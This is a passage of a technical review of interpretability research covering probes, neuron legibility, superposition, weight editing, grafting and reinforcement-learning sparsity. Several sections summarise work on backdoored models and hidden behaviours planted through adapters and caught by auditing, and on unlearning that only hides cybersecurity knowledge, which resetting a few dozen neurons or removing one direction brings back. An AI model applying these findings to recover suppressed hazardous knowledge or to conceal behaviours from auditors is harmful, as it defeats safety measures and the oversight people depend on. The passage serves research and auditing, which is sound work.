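gives high values when a bracket is open and low values when none is. The network's own weights stay fixed. Suppose the site has two activations, 2 and −1, and the probe has learned w = (1, −1) and b = −1. The total is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, which gives a probability of 88 per cent.

Researchers usually score a probe by its accuracy on inputs left out of its training. A probe can score perfectly even on activations that the network ignores, such as unit 1 of the three-unit network in the previous section. A probe can also learn the task by itself. If the activations only identify the current word, a flexible probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun and "eat" a verb, making it look as if the network had worked out the parts of speech.

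In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this kind of memorisation. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. They called the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity. On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer both identified parts of speech with about 97 per cent accuracy. But selectivity was about 26 percentage points for the linear probe and less than 5 for the probe with a hidden layer, so the latter's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

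Control tasks do not address whether the network uses the information. For that, researchers remove it and see what breaks. If v is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, they replace each activation vector with

h − (v·h)v

and then train a new probe on what remains, repeating the process until no linear probe does better than guessing. In 2021, Yanai Elazar, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues did this to BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and compared the damage with the effect of removing equally many random directions. How accurately a probe could read a property told them little about how much BERT's predictions depended on it. Removal is not a perfect test either, since it can also take out other properties that vary along with the target.

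More recent work has found the same gap between reading and control. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the prompt, in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They derived a direction from questions that Anthropic had used to build probes for detecting such behaviour. Pushing the activations along this direction worked no better than pushing them in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone looking for an unknown backdoor would not have the trigger. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents preliminary work on how a feature's connections to later parts of the network might predict whether it can be used to control the model's behaviour.

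### How few neurons a probe needs

A sparse probe uses only k neurons, and the researcher plots its accuracy as k grows. If a probe using one neuron is as accurate as a probe using a thousand, the information is representationally localised. The result depends on the choice of units, as with the rotated network in the first section.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) applied sparse probes to more than 100 features in seven language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some features, such as French text, seemed to have a dedicated neuron, mostly in the middle layers. Features more often shared neurons in the early layers, where one neuron responded to six unrelated short phrases. Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, but some features didn't follow this trend.

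Recognising French, however, is a feature rather than a procedure. The early work that came closest to examining procedures is a 2022 study of "skill neurons" by Xiaozhi Wang, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues. They adapted RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to tasks such as judging sentiment. To do this, they trained only a short list of artificial prompt tokens and left the model's weights unchanged. They then used each neuron's activation to predict a label, choosing one label if the activation was above its average and the other if it was below. Some single neurons predicted the labels well, and adding noise to the best ones hurt performance much more than adding noise to random neurons. Related tasks also tended to share their best neurons. Because the weights had not changed, these neurons must have acquired their roles in the original training.

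This is better evidence than most probing results because it is causal as well as a readout. But a neuron that predicts the label may only carry an answer that earlier neurons computed, like the ten directions that carried the finished sines and cosines in the modular-addition network. The noise would then do just as much harm as if the neuron had computed the answer itself.

### Learned dictionaries

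If a procedure looks scattered across neurons, a sparse autoencoder may make it look compact. The autoencoder rewrites the activations h as a sum f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where the directions dᵢ form a dictionary, usually with far more entries than there are neurons. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sizes of the fᵢ, so that only a few entries are active on any input. For the rotated network, a good dictionary would contain the two diagonal directions, and each copying job would then use a single entry. But researchers choose the dictionary's size and the strength of the penalty, and both affect how many entries a procedure seems to need. Dictionaries trained on networks with random weights can also score well on common summary measures. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that running a language model on an autoencoder's reconstruction at just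 one layer usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth of the computing power. Later autoencoders may do better. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons gave as sparse a description as autoencoder features, so autoencoders may not have an advantage in compactness.

### The case that neurons are already legible

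Researchers turned to dictionaries because individual neurons had seemed impossible to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic described a neuron in a one-layer language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread this kind of evidence because they took superposition to mean that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated things together more or less arbitrarily.

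The essay focuses largely on InceptionV1, the image classifier that supplied the best-known examples. Almost no neuron in its last layer was easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with architectural changes that later designs used to help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also largely interpretable. The small ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the large ones had a neuron for each kind. This is the most informative result in the essay, because a shortage of neurons should have produced more arbitrary mixtures in the small networks.

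Cammarata also reconsiders a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They had thought later neurons recovered the car from that combination, but Cammarata now says none do. Many other odd mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily think the things it detects are unrelated.

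For language models, the essay gives a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in many current language models can be negative as well as positive because they multiply two readings of the residual stream x:

activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

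SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU, and g and u are the neuron's two sets of input weights. The neuron then multiplies a fixed output vector by its activation and adds the result to the stream, so a negative activation adds a vector in the opposite direction. Counting poles is reasonable, but a neuron with a different job for each sign then counts as two clean poles. Cammarata warns that the percentages also depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what qualifies as "one thing".

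The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more systematic but tests only one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks (the experts). Zeroing the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert-neuron activations on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron they studied, and a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The judge was 95 per cent accurate at telling passages that activated the neuron from random text, a fairly easy comparison. In a harder test, activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

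Shone and Dunlap (2026) came to a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. They looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", although its inputs alone make it look polysemantic. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them.

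For 15 of 18 facts, the researchers still had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons before the model lost the right answer, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact. When the researchers intervened on the neurons behind "Gabriel García Márquez" as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer, as though the remaining clues still applied. Llama-3.1-8B has about 460,000 MLP neurons, so even 273 is only 0.06 per cent of them. Such a fact counts as localised if the limit is a thousandth of the model's neurons.

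### The case for superposition

Elhage and colleagues argue that networks overlap features that are rarely active. Their argument still applies to language models, because most of what a language model has learned is irrelevant to any given sentence. It would also lead us to expect the phrase-detecting neurons in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, since there are many specific phrases and each one is rare.

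There is also evidence from image networks, including InceptionV1, which Cammarata retrained. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers, where researchers had long known of neurons that detect curves at various angles. The autoencoders found more curve detectors that filled gaps in the set, and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. Cammarata's architectural explanation mainly concerns the late layers, so it doesn't obviously account for these early-layer results. For AlexNet, another image classifier, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did.

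The AlexNet result is evidence against neurons being the best units, but it is weaker evidence for superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can respond to unrelated things without superposition, for instance when features lie at right angles to each other but not along the neurons' axes. This happens in the rotated network, which has as many hidden units as jobs.

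Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes that a well-trained transformer compresses features in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, 460,000 neurons write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, about 112 for each dimension, so their output vectors must overlap even if the neurons themselves are not in superposition. If Linsefors is right, the evidence that neurons are legible and the evidence for superposition largely concern different parts of the network.

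Published replies to Goodfire have concentrated on how many neurons a model needs. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models to find the smallest share of neurons that kept the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many for each token.

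| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The model that Goodfire tested also looks less sparse when all its neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. Including its neurons raises the share kept from about 8 to about 18 per cent, although only 12 per cent are needed if all the neurons are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router, which assigns tokens to experts, had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai has not checked whether this is also true of the model Goodfire tested.

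These results are compatible with the claim that most neurons have one main job, because a model could use 286,000 such neurons on a token. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of that claim. The counts cover everything the model does with a token, so they don't show how many neurons one procedure needs. A different limit, which testingthewaters (2026) raises in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, is that nobody outside the leading companies can check whether the same methods work on models with unpublished designs.

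### What finetuning reuses and unlearning leaves behind

If neurons have stable roles, further training (finetuning) might change a model's behaviour mainly by using existing neurons differently. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared finetuned models with their original versions, neuron by neuron, and concluded that finetuning reuses functions from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text.

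凤凰网 reports on an auditing experiment for which Shone and Dunlap collected 68 LoRA adapters, small add-ons that finetune a model without altering its original weights. Fifty-eight produced hidden behaviours, such as giving hints about a secret word while refusing to reveal it, and 10 were clean controls. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 three times with each set of tools, without being told what the model had learned.

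| What the auditor could use | Correct audits, out of 174 |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the directions that finetuning had changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, and neuron readings | 75% |

The improvement from 61 to 75 per cent suggests that neurons kept their old meanings, because otherwise their readings would have misled the auditor. But this evidence is indirect and doesn't show what share of neurons kept their roles. LoRA's design also favours reuse, since it makes only a limited kind of change. Finetuning all the weights might create more new roles.

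Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap tested 23 unlearned models on WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. When the models had to choose a letter, some scored close to 25 per cent, which is what guessing would give. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer. In 14 of the 23, the right answer still ranked first for most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

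The internal evidence suggests how the methods hid the models' knowledge. Some in effect installed a backdoor that disrupted the model's computation when it processed text about cybersecurity. These included the methods that looked most successful on the standard test. Four others (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR) blocked the answer near the output. The right answer seemed to form in earlier layers, but neurons that are active on all text then suppressed it. These neurons fired 3 to 50 times as strongly as before, and up to several hundred times as strongly with TAR.

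In several of the models, returning a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought some suppressed answers back to first place. With two further methods, K-FADE and CUT, the researchers removed a single direction along which unlearning had shifted the activations. The right answer then came first on 72 to 84 per cent of questions, up from 32 to 47 per cent. This agrees with a 2024 experiment in which Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts. Accuracy on other facts, which the models could not have inferred from the first set, recovered to 88 per cent of its original level.

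In these cases, a few dozen neurons controlled whether the model would give the answers, but the knowledge was stored elsewhere. A researcher who started from the unlearned model and found that changing those neurons brought back its cybersecurity knowledge might well have concluded, wrongly, that the neurons stored that knowledge.

### Legible neurons and localised procedures

Each neuron can be easy to interpret without the procedure being localised, and vice versa. Nikankin and colleagues could describe most of the important arithmetic neurons in Llama3-8B with simple rules, but subtraction depended on many of them at once. In the rotated network, the hidden units are hard to interpret, but each job has a single direction.

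A procedure can also depend on a small set of neurons that other procedures use. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) identified about 5 per cent of a model's neurons as "safety neurons", and patching their activations alone restored over 90 per cent of its safety performance. These neurons overlapped heavily with those most important for helpfulness, though helpfulness required a different pattern of activation. Deleting them would therefore harm both safety and helpfulness. Similarly, removing the single "John" neuron to suppress knowledge of a hacking tool also weakens the model's answer about the Gospel.

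Subject-verb agreement is the most promising recent example of a procedure located in a few neurons. In English, a verb has to agree with its subject even when another noun comes between them, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". Arora and colleagues found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control the verb's form. That is far fewer than the thousands involved in arithmetic, and the result doesn't depend on a learned dictionary. But it isn't evidence that those neurons do nothing else, or that they find the subject. Finding the subject requires moving information between words, so it must involve attention heads.

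## Editing and transplanting weights

Editing changes a network's weights permanently, while ablation and patching interfere with a network that is otherwise left as training made it. Editing therefore seems to test more directly where a behaviour is stored. However, several experiments suggest that rewriting a behaviour by changing one small region is weak evidence that the behaviour was stored there.

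### Writing a fact into one matrix

After tracing facts to the middle MLPs of GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues tried to write new facts into those layers. Their method, rank-one model editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory. The neuron activations that enter the matrix are a key, k, and the output, Wk, is the value stored under that key. When the model has just processed "Space Needle", the key identifies the building, and the value is the information about it that the layer adds to the residual stream.

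To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method first needs a key. It runs the model on 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the activations at the last token. Then it searches for a value, a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to what it was. With the key k\* and the value v\* in hand, a single formula gives the new weights:

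new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ  where  Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*. The formula uses the matrix C, which records how keys vary in ordinary text and is estimated from Wikipedia, to choose the change that disturbs other memories least. For example, take a memory with two inputs, one output and W = (3, 5). The key (1, 1) gives 8, and we want 18. Suppose that in ordinary text the two inputs are uncorrelated, and that the first has an average square of 9 and the second an average square of 1. The formula then adds 1 to the first weight and 9 to the second, which gives 18 with an average squared disturbance to other outputs of 90. Adding 5 to each weight would also give 18, but the disturbance would be 250.

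"Rank one" means that every row of the change is a multiple of the same row. Two vectors describe the whole change, yet it can alter all of the roughly 10 million weights in the matrix. Such an edit is limited to one matrix and one direction of input, but not to a few weights.

Meng and colleagues tested edits that inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, and judged them by three scores. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one. The paraphrase score tests generalisation by taking the same share for reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score tests for side effects by checking whether the old answer stays more probable for similar subjects, for which it is true.

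| | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Finetuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Finetuning one layer, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |

ROME was the only one of these methods to do well on all three. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model credited Curie with inventing the first vaccine, though the prompt had not mentioned medicine. Its description of the physicist Robert Millikan did not change.

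ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing the model's answer about where the Space Needle is doesn't change its answer when asked for a famous landmark in Seattle. That takes a second edit. So ROME changes an association but not the procedures that use it. Meng and colleagues did not test numerical or logical knowledge, and it is hard to see how the method could edit a procedure such as addition, because each key stands for one subject and addition has no single subject.

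### Edits that ignore the trace

Meng and colleagues also tried the edit at every layer. It generalised best in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, which is roughly where the trace had peaked. They took this as confirmation that the facts were stored there. But they had averaged both results over many facts, and the averages can agree even if the trace of a particular fact doesn't predict where to edit it.

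Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing with editing fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly through the model's 28 MLP layers, then edited each fact at nine different layers. ROME usually edits layer 6 of this model, and MEMIT, a related method, spreads its change over a range of layers around it. For a substantial share of the facts, the trace peaked well outside that range, in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits at layer 6 still nearly always succeeded.

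Their main measure of success was the rewrite score, where p is the probability of the new answer:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

An edit's score is the increase it produces in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest increase possible. Raising the probability from 2 to 99 per cent therefore scores 0.97/0.98, or about 99 per cent. The average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. If a trace shows where a fact is stored, edits at layer 6 should work best on the facts with the strongest traces there. The correlation between trace strength and edit score at that layer was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse on those facts. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

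Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent and the tracing effect 1.6 per cent. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the share explained only to 94.8 per cent.

These figures probably overstate how much the choice of layer matters. Almost every edit succeeded except in the last layer, so much of the variation must come from failures there, which left little for tracing to predict. That can't fully explain tracing's poor predictions, though, because it did no better in settings with more variation. Hase and colleagues also tried to find a link between tracing and edit success in four other editing problems, each closer in some respect to what tracing does.

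| Editing problem | Prompt | What the edit does |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | Normal | Raises a false answer |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Raises the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Lowers the true answer |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Raises the true answer further |
| Fact forcing | Subject hidden by noise | Raises the true answer |

They ran the four new problems with ROME, with MEMIT, and with finetuning of one layer or five. On average, the choice of layer now explained only 58.5 per cent of the variation. Tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points, when finetuning was used on fact forcing, a problem that copies tracing almost exactly and has little practical use. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

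Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, though only some do. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can outweigh the others. If layer 17 adds 4 to the score for "Seattle" and an edited layer 6 adds 10 to the score for "Paris", the model will answer "Paris" even though layer 17 still stores the old fact. The unlearned models in the previous section similarly retained knowledge that their answers did not show. Hase and colleagues acknowledge a problem with their explanation. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so it ought to matter where information enters the stream. They tested only short English prompts about facts, in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

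Researchers can edit a model's weights without first locating where the relevant information is stored. *CounterMoral* (2026) applied ROME to moral judgements in GPT-2 XL at a software library's default layer, and did not use causal tracing to choose the layer.

### Random heads do as well

Hase and colleagues compared a trace with edits across whole layers. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested smaller units and a behaviour broader than a single fact. They started from an earlier method for making a model more truthful, which trains a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads of Alpaca-7B, keeps the 16 heads whose probes best separate true answers from false ones, and adds a fixed vector to the output of each. Editing the 16 chosen heads this way worked far better than editing 16 random ones. Most readers would take this as good evidence that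 the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

But the comparison was unfair to the random heads, because the method calculates its vectors from the same activations as the probes, so a head with a poor probe also gets a poor vector. Wang and Veitch instead used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Editing the chosen heads then worked about as well as finetuning that could use every head, and in many cases so did editing the random ones. When they edited single heads, five of 24 picked at random matched the full finetuning, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

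The single-head result is slightly less extreme than it sounds, because the edit can use information from outside the head. In the formula, the edit writes through one head, but the strength of what it writes depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in that layer. This doesn't vindicate the probes, since edits at every other location could use outside information too.

These experiments refute the common inference that a successful edit at a predicted location confirms the prediction, because edits in both studies worked no better there than elsewhere. Hase and colleagues still accept that tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact, and that the middle MLPs help to recall it. Neither study shows that facts or truthfulness are distributed, because even if edits at a hundred places can each override an answer, the answer may come from only one of those places in the unedited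 model.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to procedures. One well-chosen vector is enough to override a single answer, but replacing addition with subtraction would take a different vector for each pair of numbers. There may be far fewer places in a network where a small edit could make this change.

### Grafting a skill

Finetuning offers another way to look for procedures in weights, because the researcher has copies of the model from before and after it learned the skill. Every weight outside the difference is the same in both. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, asked how much of the difference was necessary. They copied some of the finetuned values into the original model and left everything else alone:

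grafted weight = m × finetuned weight + (1 − m) × original weight

The mask m is 1 for the weights they copied and 0 for the rest. They finetuned RoBERTa on 13 language tasks and trained a mask for each. Copying fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01 per cent of the total, recovered over 95 per cent of the finetuned model's accuracy. The grafted model scored 92.4 per cent on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and the finetuned model scored 92.3. The results were a little worse on tasks that compare two sentences. For example, accuracy fell from 88.0 to 84.7 per cent on deciding whether a sentence answers a question. Since guessing would score 50 per cent, that graft kept about 91 per cent of the finetuned model's improvement over guessing.

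When Panigrahi and colleagues finetuned one model on eight tasks together, the masks for different tasks hardly overlapped, and each graft helped only its own task and a few similar ones. Combining the masks for a group of tasks recovered about 70 per cent of the gains on that group but helped little on the others. This is good evidence that skills can be localised to particular weights and edited there, though it doesn't show the same for facts.

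The minimum size of a graft depends on how the model was trained, as the number of neurons did in the addition networks. The single-task grafts came from models finetuned with plain gradient descent. With AdamW, small grafts failed unless training also penalised the total movement of the weights. Copying the weights that had moved furthest worked much less well than copying the ones selected using the mask. Panigrahi and colleagues trained the mask on the task itself, so choosing the weights was a form of learning, and the graft may be a more compact solution than the one the finetuned model uses.

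### How few weights reinforcement learning changes

In supervised finetuning, a model learns to imitate answers that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, it usually writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, so it bears more directly on procedures. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models from before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights were unchanged, compared with 6 to 15 per cent after supervised finetuning.

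They then repeated the training from the starting model, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. In two experiments, this produced nearly the same weights as the first run, and test scores that were as good or better. The same weights also tended to change when they varied the training. Two runs with different random seeds shared about 60 per cent of their changed weights, compared with 37 per cent expected by chance.

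If the procedure is stored in the changed weights, it is not in a very small part of the network. Five per cent of a 7-billion-parameter model is 350 million weights, and the changes were spread about evenly over nearly all the weight matrices, although *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports more changes in the intermediate layers. Reinforcement learning itself may not be the reason so few weights changed. When a model had supervised finetuning on its own correct answers, 91 per cent of the weights stayed the same. In models trained on preferences over text unlike their own, Mukherjee and colleagues found that only about 7 per cent stayed the same. A model seems to change less when it learns from text it was already likely to write.

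Part of the effect comes from rounding. Language models usually store weights in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the gaps between values are wider for larger numbers. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), an update smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size is lost to rounding. A weight of 0.5 has to move by about 0.002 before its stored value changes. The gradients are dense, so training pushes on most of the weights, but reinforcement learning takes such small steps that rounding hides many of the changes. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) summarises a fuller account in which small steps, rounding and the structure of the pretrained weights all contribute.

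The measured share of unchanged weights also depends on how changes are counted. Mukherjee and colleagues counted weights that changed by up to 0.00001 as unchanged, which can miss real changes to very small weights. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a test that allows for the varying gaps between the values the number format can store. Reinforcement learning still changed fewer weights than supervised finetuning, but the difference was smaller than in the earlier count, and one model kept only 36.3 per cent of its weights unchanged.

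The choice of optimiser has an even larger effect on how many weights change. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with AdamW and with plain gradient descent. Average scores on six tests were nearly identical, at 55.6 and 55.8 per cent. Yet AdamW changed 8.7 per cent of the weights, several hundred times as many as plain gradient descent, which changed fewer than 0.02 per cent. The skill being learned therefore can't by itself determine how many weights change.

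Researchers can also choose in advance which weights to train. In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) scored each weight of Qwen3-1.7B-Base by how sensitive the model's probabilities for its own answers were to changes in that weight. They then trained only the highest-scoring weights on mathematics. Training 0.1 per cent of the weights gave 85 per cent of the improvement from full training, and training 5 per cent gave 99 per cent. Random sets of the same size did worse. The score does not depend on which answers are right, so it finds weights that strongly affect the model's answers, and there is no reason to think that those weights hold the mathematics. Zhang and colleagues add that the useful subset need not be unique.

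### Thirteen numbers

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the maths problems in GSM8K and compared reinforcement learning with supervised finetuning when very few parameters were trained.

| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

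These 13 parameters are not 13 of the model's weights. The method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix W like this:

new W = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the strongest input and output directions already in W, and the P's are fixed random matrices. Training sets only the v's, which many matrices share, so changing one of these 13 numbers changes weights throughout the model. The updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured were small in a different sense. They left most weights unchanged, but within each matrix the changes pointed in almost every possible direction.

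Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 26 bytes, about as much as 26 characters of plain text. That is too little to explain how to solve word problems to a reader who didn't already know nearly all of it, so nearly all of the procedure must have been in the model before this training began. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, for example towards writing longer solutions.

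Other results support the same conclusion. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best score. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, whose pretraining data may have included similar problems. The size of the gain also depends on how the untrained model is tested. In a wider comparison that used another group's baseline, the same model scored 88.2 per cent on GSM8K with no training and 91.8 per cent with 13 parameters, a gain of 3.6 points rather than 15. The untrained model's scores in the two tests differ by 12 points, probably because of things like the prompt and the answer format. The gains on harder problems were larger. Averaged over six sets of problems, the score rose from 40.3 per cent to 50.1 with 13 parameters, 53.2 with 196, and 55.2 with full finetuning.

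### A switch and the machine it starts

A light switch controls a whole factory's lighting, and nobody would look inside it for the lamps. The same mistake is easier to make with weights. Take the two-neuron network from the first section that detects when exactly one of its inputs is on, and add one more neuron and an output weight g:

A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)  B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)  D = ReLU(A − 2B)  output = g × D

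Suppose g is 0 after pretraining, so the output is always 0, and finetuning sets g to 1 without changing the network's other six weights. Grafting the new g into the original network recovers the whole skill, and resetting it removes the skill. Every test in this section would therefore place the procedure in g, even though the value of g doesn't determine which procedure it switches on. If D's input weights were 0 and 1 instead of 1 and −2, D would detect when both inputs are on, and the same change to g would switch that on instead.

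A small change that produces a skill could therefore switch on a procedure stored elsewhere in the model, contain the procedure itself, or do something in between, such as connecting parts that already existed. When Panigrahi and colleagues kept a region of the finetuned model and set all the other weights to zero, even regions with 90 per cent of the weights could not do the task without retraining. So the 8,500 grafted weights certainly can't do the task alone. However, zeroing so much of the model probably also destroys its ability to read a sentence, which any language task needs, so the test can't show what else the zeroed weights contribute.

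A more informative experiment would transplant the change into a model that lacks the procedure. Some developers publish copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining. A researcher could finetune the final model, find the smallest graft that gives it the skill, and add the same changes to an early copy that cannot do the task. In the toy network, this amounts to setting g to 1 while A, B and D still have random weights, which would not produce the skill. If the skill did appear in the early copy, the graft would have to contain most of the procedure. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the early copy may represent its inputs differently. As a control, the researcher would also need to check that a graft works for a skill whose parts the early copy already has.

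Other tests could back it up.

| Test | If the change is a switch | If the change contains the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Add it to an early copy without the skill | The skill does not appear | The skill appears |
| Give the original model worked examples, or many attempts | It often succeeds | It mostly fails |
| Ablate parts outside the change that are not needed for general language ability | The skill can fail | The skill survives |
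| Train other small sets of weights instead | Many work about as well | Few do |

The five random heads that Wang and Veitch found look like switches on the last test. The high-leverage weights that Zhang and colleagues picked before training do too, though less clearly. For the reasoning models, the 26-byte limit is already strong evidence of a switch. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, though, which their models had practised in pretraining. A better test of storage would teach a model a newly invented operation and measure how small the update could be before the model failed on new examples.

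## Splitting the weights into components

A finetuned model's weights are the sum of the original weights and a change. Parameter decomposition also splits a network's weights into a sum, but it doesn't need an earlier copy of the network. It writes the full list of weights as a sum of many lists of the same length, called parameter components, and tries to find components such that the network needs only a few of them to process any one input. If a component is used for only one procedure, researchers can identify it as that procedure's component, even when every weight involved also serves other procedures.

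The rotated network from the first section, which copies x₁ to output 1 and x₂ to output 2, has a good decomposition into two components. The first contains the two weights from x₁ and the two weights into output 1, with zeros everywhere else. The second contains the other four weights, so the two components add up to the full network. When x₂ is zero, removing all or part of the second component doesn't change the outputs. Each weight in this example belongs to only one component, but in general components can overlap, so a weight of 0.7 might get 0.5 from one and 0.2 from another.

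### From gradients to random masks

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) set three requirements for a decomposition. The components must add up to the original weights, each input must need as few of them as possible, and each component must be simple, meaning that it involves few layers and few directions within each layer. They imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons spread over several layers, and argue that a single direction in the space of all possible weights would still implement the fact. Moving the weights along that direction would change the output only when the network uses the fact.

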